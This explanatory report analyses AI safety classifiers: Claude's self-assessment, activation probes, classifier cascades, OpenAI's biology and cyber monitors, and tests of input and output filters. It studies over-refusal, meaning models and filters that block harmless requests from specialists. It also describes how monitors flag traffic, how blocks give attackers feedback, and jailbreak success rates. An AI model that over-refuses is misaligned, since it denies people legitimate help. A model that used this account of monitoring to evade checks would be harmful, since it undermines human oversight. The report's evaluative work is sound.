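Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory, in the KV cache. Only the added instruction and Claude's short reply need new computation. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in a Bangladeshi newspaper, puts this at about 10 extra tokens and less than 2% more computing, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. Ten tokens would barely hold a one-sentence explanation, so that is presumably the length of the reply when there is nothing to report. The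 lower computing figure is plausible because nearly all of the computation for Sharma and colleagues' classifiers came from reading long inputs a second time, which self-assessment avoids.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger model prompted to act as a classifier. Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier marked as potentially harmful and 94% of high-priority conversations, both at a false positive rate of 1%.

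The 78% thus measures agreement with another classifier, and may differ from the share of truly harmful conversations that self-assessment catches. The 1% false positive rate is presumably measured against the same classifier. If so, it leaves out harmless conversations that both systems flag and includes harmful ones that only self-assessment flags, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds details of the training. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first wrote assessments that followed the full safety rules, and Claude learned to imitate them. Claude then practised in simulated conversations, where it earned a score for correct formatting, the right verdict and categories, noting whether it had refused, and assigning a priority close to the stronger model's. Because Claude learned to imitate these assessments,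 it can inherit the stronger model's blind spots and false alarms.

Larger models did much better, with 凤凰网 reporting a recall of about 16% for the smallest of four sizes and 96% for the largest, at a 1% false positive rate. The 96% is well above the 78% for Fable 5, so the two figures probably come from different tests. Recall hardly fell when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data and tested on those subjects. This suggests that Claude draws on a general understanding of harm, which should also help it recognise a harmless request on an unfamiliar subject.

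A separate classifier, however, would be more independent. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that the model is judging a conversation it has just taken part in. Small moderation models capture less of the context, but whatever led the main model to cooperate has not influenced them. O'Shei is concerned with missed misuse, but lack of independence could affect false positives as well. If Claude mistakes a toxicologist's question for a poisoner's and refuses it, the same misunderstanding will probably shape its assessment. The company would then have a refusal and a flag that appear to support each other, although both come from one mistake.

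### Why 1% may be acceptable for review but not for blocking

If Anthropic used self-assessment to block answers, a 1% false positive rate would block an answer in 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. Someone with ten harmless conversations a day would have a 95% chance of losing at least one answer in a month, if errors were independent. The rate is about twenty times the 0.05% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged on live traffic. Because Claude makes the assessment only after it has finished responding, the system would also have to hold back every answer until Claude had assessed it.

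Blocking would also help less than one would expect from the recall figures. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%. A blocked attacker learns immediately that something triggered the block and can keep adjusting, whereas silent review gives no such feedback.

With silent review, a false positive doesn't interrupt the user, but it does create work for Anthropic. If people had to read every flagged conversation, a 1% false positive rate would still be far too high. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, as in the earlier example, self-assessment would correctly flag 78 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

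Anthropic makes this manageable by looking for patterns. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups the flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. In a hypothetical example, an account with 200 harmless conversations a day would receive two false flags on average, with about a one in 25,000 chance of ten or more. If 20 of the 200 conversations were harmful, the account would receive about 17 flags. The number of flags can therefore separate the two accounts clearly, even though the false positive rate makes a single flag almost meaningless.

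The cases Anthropic has described fit this pattern of repeated misuse. Through self-assessment, the company found more than 100,000 violations involving child sexual abuse from a single customer, which it reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led the company to a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to automate investment scams.

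The arithmetic depends on errors being scattered at random, and they probably aren't. If a toxicology laboratory's normal questions had a 10% chance of a false flag, its 200 daily conversations would produce about 20 flags, slightly more than the account with 20 harmful conversations would produce. Grouping filters out the isolated mistakes that affect ordinary users but moves specialists to the top of the list. Anthropic has a partial remedy for security researchers. 凤凰网 describes an allow-list tag in the assessment instruction that marks a customer as legitimately looking for flaws in a particular system, so that Claude passes work on that system but still flags attacks on others.

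Even a silent false positive has some downside for the user. Business Today notes that Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for investigation, so an employee may later read an innocent person's questions about poisons or draft of a violent novel. The user doesn't know the conversation was flagged, so they have no reason to rephrase or complain, as they could if they had been blocked.

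## Triggers that read prompt and answer together

Unlike an output trigger, an exchange classifier reads the question as well as the answer, so it can recognise "Kill the parent first" as ordinary advice about a server. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic adopted the method because classifiers that read each side alone missed harm that was visible only in the pair. The extra context should also help harmless users, and the team's published refusal rates allow a rough check of this.

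### Scoring the prompt, then the growing answer

The classifier scores the prompt first, then rescores the exchange after each new batch of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no special training for this task. This probably worked because the classifier's input had always been whole conversations, which include the model's earlier answers.

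An exchange classifier makes some of the same mistakes as an input trigger because it scores the prompt first. If the harmless bleach question alone scores above the threshold, the system blocks it, and the model never writes the advice about fresh air. If the question scores just below the threshold, the model can answer, and its first-aid advice can lower the score. The classifier can also raise a false alarm on each batch it scores.

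The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older design that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison, because a model the size of Haiku has to read every answer. In the older design, a smaller model read the answers. The team then looked for ways to reduce the cost.

### A weighted sum of the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

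z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t stands for the activations at token t, w for the weights and b for a constant. The result, z_t, is a logit, a score that can take any value. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50%, 4 means about 98% and −4 about 2%.

The activations at any point in the answer depend on the prompt as well as on the answer so far. The probe is therefore an exchange classifier too, although it never processes the text itself. The guarded model has already done nearly all the computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computation this saves with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

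The probe did almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 in tests on recorded attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If it could refuse requests by itself, it might block a chemist's harmless questions.

### Averaging out false spikes

Like an output trigger, a probe that scores every token can stop a harmless answer because of one mistaken high score. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the logits over neighbouring tokens, using a window of 16 tokens in training.

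Suppose 15 tokens in a window have a logit of −5 and one has a logit of 5. Without averaging, the probe would give that token a 99.3% probability of harm. The average over the window is (5 − 75) / 16, or about −4.4, which corresponds to a probability of 1.2%. If the text has turned harmful, the high scores continue, and the average passes 50% at the ninth such token. At 50 tokens a second, the delay is less than a fifth of a second.

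Longer windows suppress more spikes but also dilute short harmful passages, and in the team's tests performance peaked at around 16 tokens. The basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is an extreme case because it averages over the whole text, so 100 harmful tokens in an exchange of 10,000 would contribute only 1% of the average. For live use, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight and requires storing only one number.

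They also changed how the training penalises errors. Sharma and colleagues had used a running maximum to make isolated spikes costly. The probe's training instead gives each token a weight in the loss:

weight_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ), summed over all scored tokens k

The z here are the averaged logits, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In the earlier example of a harmless 600-token answer that scores 0.01 everywhere except for one token at 0.9, that token would receive about 60% of the total weight, making the loss about 100 times what it would be if all tokens counted equally.

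The weighting also helps with answers that begin alike but end differently. In the earlier example, ordinary training gave the opening "Chloramine gas forms when" a score of 0.3. With the new weighting, tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless and base its score on what follows. That should reduce false positives on textbook openings. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe's detection at the same WildChat refusal rate. Combining them worked best and also outperformed the running maximum.

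### Why the first stage can afford many false alarms

The final system is a cascade. The probe watches all traffic, and when its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. It then combines their logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The second classifier can override the probe, but only if it is confident enough. Suppose the probe gives a harmless exchange a logit of 4, equivalent to a 98% chance of harm. If the classifier gives it −6, the final logit is −0.5, or 38%. If the classifier gives it −2, equivalent to a 12% chance of harm, the final logit is 1.3, or 79%. Whether the exchange gets through in either case depends on the threshold.

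Combining two scores works best when the classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked recorded attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. This is plausible, since the probe uses the guarded model's activations while both separate classifiers use text. Because the comparison used attacks, it is only indirect evidence that the probe and the Haiku classifier also rank harmless requests differently.

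In the trial on live traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of queries and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or 55,000 escalations and 500 flags per million queries. The second check therefore cleared about 99% of the escalated queries. A false alarm from the probe only uses some computing and perhaps causes a short delay, so the developer can set the probe's threshold low.

The error rates of a simple two-stage cascade, in which both stages must flag a request, multiply:

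recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here r₁ and f₁ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the first stage escalates, and r₂ and f₂ are the corresponding shares of escalated requests that the second stage flags. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. The first stage escalates 98 of them, along with about 55,000 (5.5%) of the harmless ones. The second stage flags 95 of the 98 and about 410 (0.75%) of the 55,000. The cascade has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of about 0.04%, compared with 5.5% for the first stage alone.

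A request that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so r₁ limits the recall of the whole system, which is another reason to set the first threshold low. f₂ is usually higher than the second stage's false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because different classifiers tend to flag the same harmless requests. For example, in an earlier version of the cascade, the second stage flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations when it ran alone, and the first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. If the two stages' flags had been unrelated, the cascade would have refused about 0.01% of traffic. It refused 0.036%, although part of the gap may come from differences between WildChat and Anthropic's traffic.

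The computing cost also follows a simple formula:

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. In the earlier cascade, the first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second. If c₂ is 1 and e is 0.10, the cost per request is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is almost zero and the cost falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same reduction.

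The fewer cases a cascade escalates, the more computation it saves. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a cascade that looks for features of chatbot replies that might harm users psychologically, such as a model claiming to have emotions. Its linear first stage passes 27.0% of cases to a language model acting as judge, so it avoids about 73% of the judge's calls, compared with nearly 95% for Anthropic's probe. The cascade had higher precision than the judge alone but lower recall, as expected when both stages must flag a case.

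### Refusal rates of four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The relative cost is the computing that each safeguard needs, with the older design set to 100.

| System | Guarded model | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
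| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier refused about half as many queries as the separate classifiers, 380 per million instead of 730. The added context may well explain part of the reduction, but the new system also used a larger model to read answers, and the two systems guarded different models, whose users may ask for different things. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in guarded models has little effect on their comparison of resistance to attacks. That argument doesn't apply to refusal rates, which depend on what ordinary users ask.

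The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade can be compared more directly because both guarded Opus 4. Their refusal rates were nearly identical, and the cascade used less than a fifth as much compute. Some of that saving came from newer classifier models and more efficient software rather than from the cascade design.

The final system uses by far the least compute, but it refused 500 queries per million (0.050%), 140 more than the two-stage cascade. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science could explain some of the increase, as could the change from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The period of measurement may matter as well. Cunningham and colleagues say the 0.050% comes from a shadow deployment that ran through December 2025, but in their appendix they describe the refusal rates as coming from the first week after deployment.

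All four figures are refusal rates, so they set only an upper limit on false positives. The final system refused 0.050% of queries, so it wrongly refused at most one in 2,000. Leniency doesn't appear to explain this low rate. Testers whom Anthropic paid to attack the systems found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the separate classifiers. The final system's rate of serious weaknesses per attempt is about a quarter as high, though one weakness is too few for a precise comparison.

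The older design in this table is Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the system for which Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38% in 2025. Both have separate input and output classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues used a smaller output classifier and rules that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also set stricter limits on refusals, choosing thresholds at which the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, whereas Sharma and colleagues allowed an increase in false positives of up to 0.5% on multi-turn ones. The 0.38% is about five times the 0.073%, so the thresholds alone might explain most of the gap. Chance probably doesn't explain it, because a rate of 0.073% would have produced fewer than four extra refusals in Sharma and colleagues' sample of 5,000 conversations, and they found about 19.

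### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a cascade that begins with a fast topic classifier, which checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor (a model that works through a problem before giving a verdict) compares the content with a list of categories of dangerous biological information and decides whether the user may see it. The cascade runs on user messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

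The split makes sense because reasoning is slow. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies content by reasoning from a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that such a model can take a lot of time and computing, and that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

The GPT-5 card reuses test results from OpenAI's earlier card for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content, and in the test the classifier had 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. About a quarter of what it escalated was not about biology. These false positives matter little to users because the reasoning monitor checks the content before the system acts on it.

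OpenAI tested the monitor itself on a deliberately hard set of cases, made up of successful attacks that an older monitor had missed and borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand. Its recall was 83.8% and its precision 64.7%, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. These figures don't determine a false positive rate, because precision depends on the proportion of harmful cases in the test. The false positive rate would be about 46% if half the cases were harmful and about 15% if a quarter were. Neither rate would apply to ordinary biology questions. OpenAI acknowledges that it chose high recall at the expense of precision and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

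A topic classifier also concentrates errors on specialists. Suppose the reasoning monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless biology messages. Someone who writes about biology in one message out of 20 would have about one message in 2,000 wrongly blocked. A biologist, whose work messages almost always trigger the topic classifier, would have about one in 100 wrongly blocked. Anthropic's probe detects signs of harm rather than a subject, so in principle it can let most biology through at the first stage. Its higher flag rate on harmless science suggests that it still responds partly to the subject.

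By April 2026 OpenAI was using the same two tiers for cybersecurity in GPT-5.5. With the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe does. For higher-risk uses, a flag from one of these classifiers pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the text resumes, so a false alarm at the first stage only delays the answer. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

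The GPT-5.6 card gives the recall of the complete system on a new set of difficult cases:

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 71.6% | 81.0% | 81.6% |

The overall figures presumably count a case as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. In biology, checking prompts as well as answers adds about five percentage points to the recall from checking answers alone. In cybersecurity, it adds less than one. Each extra check can also produce false positives, but OpenAI gives no false positive rate alongside these figures. The 94.8% is not evidence of an improvement on GPT-5's 83.8%, which describes the reasoning monitor alone on a different test.

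An outside test gives some idea of how safeguards affect harmless users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, which tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards in place. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from about 1% to 4.7%.

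The triggers may not be responsible for most of that rise. SecureBio counted an exchange as refused if the system blocked it or the model itself avoided giving a real answer. In OpenAI's own biology test of the models without their monitors, unnecessary refusals rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra. The two tests use different requests, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much of the rise the monitor caused. Some of the blocks are also deliberate, because OpenAI uses the monitor to withhold certain dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, from people outside its programme for vetted researchers. A virologist without that access may lose a legitimate answer even when both tiers classify the request as OpenAI intended.

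## Tests that compare input and output filters

Companies that sell access to language models usually call their blocking triggers filters or guardrails. Several groups have tested these filters on both prompts and answers, and most found fewer false positives when filtering answers. Part of that advantage comes from filtering answers instead of prompts, but part arises because the model had already declined to write anything alarming.

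### Three commercial platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms as they stood before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for securing AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps in those filters. Unit 42 doesn't name the platforms, which makes the results hard to check.

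The team ran the same language model on all three platforms and set every safety filter to its strictest level. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts from collections of encyclopaedia questions, maths problems, Python code and image descriptions. Some of these included words that sound dangerous out of context, such as a question about the history of the war on drugs. The team also sent 123 jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model break its rules. It chose only prompts that had worked before.

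| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at the input (of 1,000) | Answers to harmless prompts blocked at the output | Jailbreak prompts blocked at the input (of 123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 0 | 114 |

Platform 1's input filter wrongly blocked one prompt and Platform 2's blocked six, all of them requests to review harmless code. Platform 3's blocked 25 code reviews, 95 maths questions, 6 encyclopaedia questions and 5 image requests. If each of these four groups contained 250 prompts, Platform 3 blocked 10% of the code reviews and 38% of the maths questions. One blocked script only plotted a model's internal data in two or three dimensions. Unit 42 suspects that the filters react to keywords or to the format of code, much as injection detectors react to the word "override".

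Platforms 2 and 3 caught almost the same number of jailbreaks, but Platform 3 blocked about 22 times as many harmless prompts. At least on these prompts, high recall didn't require a high false positive rate.

Only Platform 3 shows a clear difference between its input and output filters. A filter that flags nothing in 1,000 attempts could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.3%, so a difference of one mistake against none means very little, and six against two could easily be chance. The output filters appear to make very few mistakes, and may make fewer than the table suggests. When Unit 42 examined Platform 2's output blocks more closely, it counted only one, and the blocked answer was harmful.

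Unit 42 also describes separate runs of the input and output filters for the jailbreak prompts but not for the harmless ones. If both filters were on for the harmless prompts, Platform 3's output filter never checked answers to the 131 prompts that its input filter blocked.

### What is left for the output filter

An output filter can only stop harmful answers that exist. Its share of the work is therefore a product of three numbers:

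share of harmful prompts stopped at the output = s × m × r

Here s is the share of harmful prompts that get past the input filter, m is the share of those that the model answers harmfully, and r is the output filter's recall on harmful answers.

Unit 42's results show how much m matters. With the input filters off, s is 1. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts, which left 14 harmful answers, so m is 11.4%. The three output filters stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the 14 (a recall of 64%, 93% and 57%), but only 7%, 11% and 7% as a share of all 123 prompts. A perfect filter would have stopped 11%. With the input filters on, nine prompts got through on Platform 3. The model replied safely to all nine, so the output filter had no harmful answers to block and blocked nothing.

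The value of m also varies greatly between models. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, and Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.16%. For every 1,000 such prompts, an output filter would have about 300 harmful answers to catch from the first model and one or two from the second, so the same filter would have a different flag rate for each model.

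The model's refusals can also hide an output filter's false positives. If the model refuses a harmless question, the filter receives only the refusal and lets it pass. This counts as a correct decision by the filter, although the user got no answer. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, which are designed to sound unsafe. An output filter behind that model would never be tested on answers to the refused prompts, some of which would probably have been the hardest to judge.

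### Adding Anthropic's classifiers one at a time

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of their system contributed to stopping attacks. They used a random 10% of the queries from their bug-bounty programme, in which invited participants tried to break a prototype for prize money. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

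Without safeguards, about 16% of the attacks succeeded. That is low for an unprotected model, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The rate fell to about 14% with ordinary safety training, to 2% when an input classifier was added, and to 0.5% when an output classifier was added as well.

Out of 1,000 attacks, the input classifier stopped about 120 that would have succeeded, and the output classifier stopped 15 of the remaining 20. These counts don't measure the classifiers' relative usefulness, because the input classifier ran first and left few successful attacks for the output classifier to stop. The output classifier wasn't tested alone, and it might have stopped many of the same 120 if it had come first.

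The test also measured only detection. Together, the two prototype classifiers it tested refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, but the results don't show which one interrupted more harmless users.

### The same classifier with and without the answer

A cleaner test runs one classifier twice, first on the prompt alone and then on the prompt with the answer. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) did this in *SoK* with three classifiers protecting Llama-3-8B, using nine kinds of attack and 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. In this report's terms, each classifier served first as an input trigger and then as an exchange classifier.

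The paper gives most false positive rates as scores scaled against the worst performer, which flagged 22.1% of the harmless prompts. The approximate rates below come from converting those scores back, assuming the best performer flagged none.

| Classifier | Attacks that succeed, prompt only | Attacks that succeed, prompt and answer | Harmless prompts flagged, prompt only | Harmless prompts flagged, prompt and answer |
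|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% | about 5% | about 1% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% | about 12% | about 2% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% | about 10% | about 2% |

Protection was nearly the same for input and output filtering, but output filtering produced about 80% fewer false positives. This is good evidence that seeing the answer helps a classifier recognise harmless requests. Llama Guard is the weakest example because it hardly protected the model in either position. Without any classifier, 23.7% of the attacks succeeded.

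Wang and colleagues also report how many attacks get past each classifier. For Llama Guard, the share falls from 70.4% when it checks the prompt alone to 22.5% when it checks the answer. The model's refusals distort these comparisons, because an attack that the model refuses counts as stopped when the classifier checks the answer, and the model refused most attacks on its own.

The model's own refusals also limit how much users benefit from the lower false positive rate. If Llama-3-8B refuses about 11% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts by itself, as in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, then running WildGuard on the prompt would leave between 12% and 23% of harmless requests unanswered, depending on how many of the prompts it flags Llama would also refuse. Running WildGuard on the prompt and answer would leave between 11% and 13% unanswered. Moving the check could therefore prevent interruptions on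 anywhere from almost none of the harmless requests to about one in eight.

On ordinary requests, the filter's position seems to matter much less. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, ran Llama Guard 2 in both positions on harmless writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks. It correctly passed 98% of them when given the prompt alone and 98% or 99% when given the answer as well. The paper rounds to whole percentages, which could hide a difference of half a point, ten times the flag rate of Anthropic's newest system. Still, the result fits the others, since a request for a cover letter looks equally harmless with or without the letter.

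Cai and colleagues also propose a compromise. Very small models first write several rough answers to the prompt, and Llama Guard 2 checks these drafts along with the prompt before the main model starts. The drafts show roughly what an answer might contain without making the user wait for the real one. With them, the classifier missed 32% fewer attacks on average than it did with the prompt alone, and it still allowed 98% of the harmless tasks. Cai and colleagues didn't test the method on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where drafts ought to help most.

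### Why classifiers score higher on prompts

Evaluations of open safety classifiers usually report F1, the average of precision and recall, separately for prompts and for answers. Two of the larger evaluations are the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of classifiers from Alibaba, and *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests 18 classifiers. The table gives F1 out of 100 for four classifiers that appear in both.

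| Classifier | Qwen Team, prompts | Qwen Team, answers | TRACE, prompts | TRACE, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 75.9 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 85.8 | 79.9 | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.3 | 83.7 | 88.3 | 83.1 |

All four do better on prompts in both evaluations, which seems to contradict the results from Wang and colleagues, but the prompt tests are easier. The Qwen Team's prompt score averages seven test sets, and two of them, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100 on them. Without those two sets, the prompt averages fall to 71.5 for Llama Guard 3, 67.2 for Llama Guard 4, 80.4 for WildGuard and 85.1 for Qwen3Guard. The gap between prompts and answers shrinks to 1.4 points for Qwen3Guard and less than a point for the other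 three.

In TRACE, the harmful prompts come from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from WildChat, so a classifier can partly tell them apart by style. The replies are harder to classify because the same four models wrote all of them. Many are safe replies to harmful prompts, and the classifier has to pass them even though it also reads the prompt. Wrongly flagging a refusal lowers a classifier's score on this test, but in use it would only replace one refusal with another.

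The threshold can matter more than whether a filter checks inputs or outputs. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which a developer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, the 4B model scored 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, it scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. The averages in the table use whichever mode scored higher on each set, but a developer can't choose the mode that way for live traffic.

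Classifiers with similar F1 scores can also differ widely in false positives. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) present a classifier designed for their company's planned chip. They report that it scores within one F1 point of the strongest open classifier while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts. They are describing their own product, but the combination is plausible, because a classifier with more false positives can reach a similar F1 score by catching more harmful prompts.

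*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) is more useful here because it gives the error rates separately. It tests 15 classifiers, including the authors' own, on Russian requests and answers. Fourteen had a lower false positive rate on answers than on requests, and 14 missed a larger share of the harm on answers. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, flagged 5% of harmless requests and missed 15% of harmful ones, while it flagged almost no harmless answers but missed 26% of harmful ones. Many of these classifiers may be more lenient towards answers, and a lower threshold for flagging answers might remove much of their advantage in false positives.

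Five of the classifiers missed similar shares of harmful requests and harmful answers, within four percentage points, and all five flagged fewer harmless answers than harmless requests. The paper's own classifier flagged 13% of harmless requests and 3% of harmless answers. This difference doesn't show that output filters work better, because many of the requests had been deliberately distorted, for example by typing them in the wrong keyboard layout. On undistorted requests, the same classifier did better than on answers, flagging 2% of the harmless requests and missing 5% of the harmful ones.

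This classifier had a higher F1 score on the distorted requests (0.85) than on answers (0.76), even though its false positive rate was about five times as high on requests. This is because 43% of the requests were harmful, compared with 6.5% of the answers, so precision was 83% on requests but only 69% on answers. The answer set also contains only about 61 harmful examples, so the classifier's recall on answers could be off by roughly ten points.

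### A fairer comparison

None of these tests shows how many wrongful blocks an output filter spares harmless users at a given level of protection. Anthropic's comparison of its four systems doesn't either, because the guarded model changed along with the triggers. A test that could show this would start with a set of harmless requests and a set of harmful ones. The harmless set would include both ordinary requests and ones that sound alarming, such as the bleach question, with results reported separately for each kind.

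The tester would then switch off all filters and save an answer to every request. For harmless requests, the answers should come from the model the company plans to deploy, because its style and caution affect what users see. For harmful requests, that model may refuse nearly everything and leave the output filter untested. Wu and colleagues therefore included two models in versions with refusals suppressed. But such a model may write answers that are more openly harmful than those an attacker could get from the deployed model, which would make them too easy for the output filter to catch.

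Each filter would run alone on these saved exchanges, so that neither could remove difficult cases before the other checked them. The attacks should also be equally unfamiliar to both filters. Sharma and colleagues point out that the prompts in their "unfamiliar" attacks used disguises missing from the input classifier's training data, but the resulting answers may have resembled those the output classifier had trained on.

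Testers can see which filter interrupts fewer harmless users by adjusting the thresholds until both filters have the same recall, meaning they catch the same share of harmful cases. Suppose that, at the default thresholds, an input filter catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 200 of 10,000 harmless requests, while an output filter catches 70% and flags 50. The output filter flags a quarter as many harmless requests at these settings. If the tester lowers its threshold until it also catches 90%, it might flag 150, only 25% fewer than the input filter. With another output filter, the advantage could disappear.

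The test also has to be large, because showing that a false positive rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless requests without a single flag. Both filters check the same requests, so the informative cases are those that only one of them flags. Harmless requests that the model itself refuses need a separate count, because otherwise a cautious model will make its output filter look better than it is.

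Matching on recall requires deciding which answers are harmful, and this is the least reliable step. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, label the same answers as refusals, safe or unsafe. Across models and test sets, the refusal rates on harmless prompts from the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.990, but the rates of unsafe answers to harmful prompts had a correlation of only 0.356. In one test, the two sets of labels put Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless prompts at 8.61% and 8.71%, but its unsafe answers at 0.11% and 1.12%. The labels differed mostly on answers that gave help indirectly or surrounded it with warnings.

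This makes sense because a refusal is usually obvious from the text, whereas calling an answer harmful requires deciding how much help is too much. Two testers with the same filters and answers but different judges could therefore set different thresholds for "90% recall". Their false positive rates would then differ too, even if everyone agreed on which requests were harmless.

Human review could help, although the audit's own check covered only 50 cases on which the judges disagreed. One author read them and sided with Llama in 47 and Qwen in 41. Those figures add up to more than 50, so they can't both count exact agreement with the judges' labels. Perhaps the author counted "refusal" and "safe" as the same verdict. A tester could instead have several people label the disputed answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, then report the false positive rate at the threshold each set of labels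 implies.

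## Training the model to judge its answer instead of the request

An assistant can refuse a harmless request even if no separate trigger fires. These refusals come from the model's training, where developers must also choose whether to judge the request or the answer.

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to judge the request. Refusal training teaches a model to answer in full if the user's intent seems acceptable and to decline if it doesn't. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes an earlier company rule that required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that looked too much like one that did. A model that follows such a rule can make the same mistakes as an input trigger.

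### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured these mistakes on real requests. The researchers, from the AI company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Everyone asking was a defender in an authorised exercise, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

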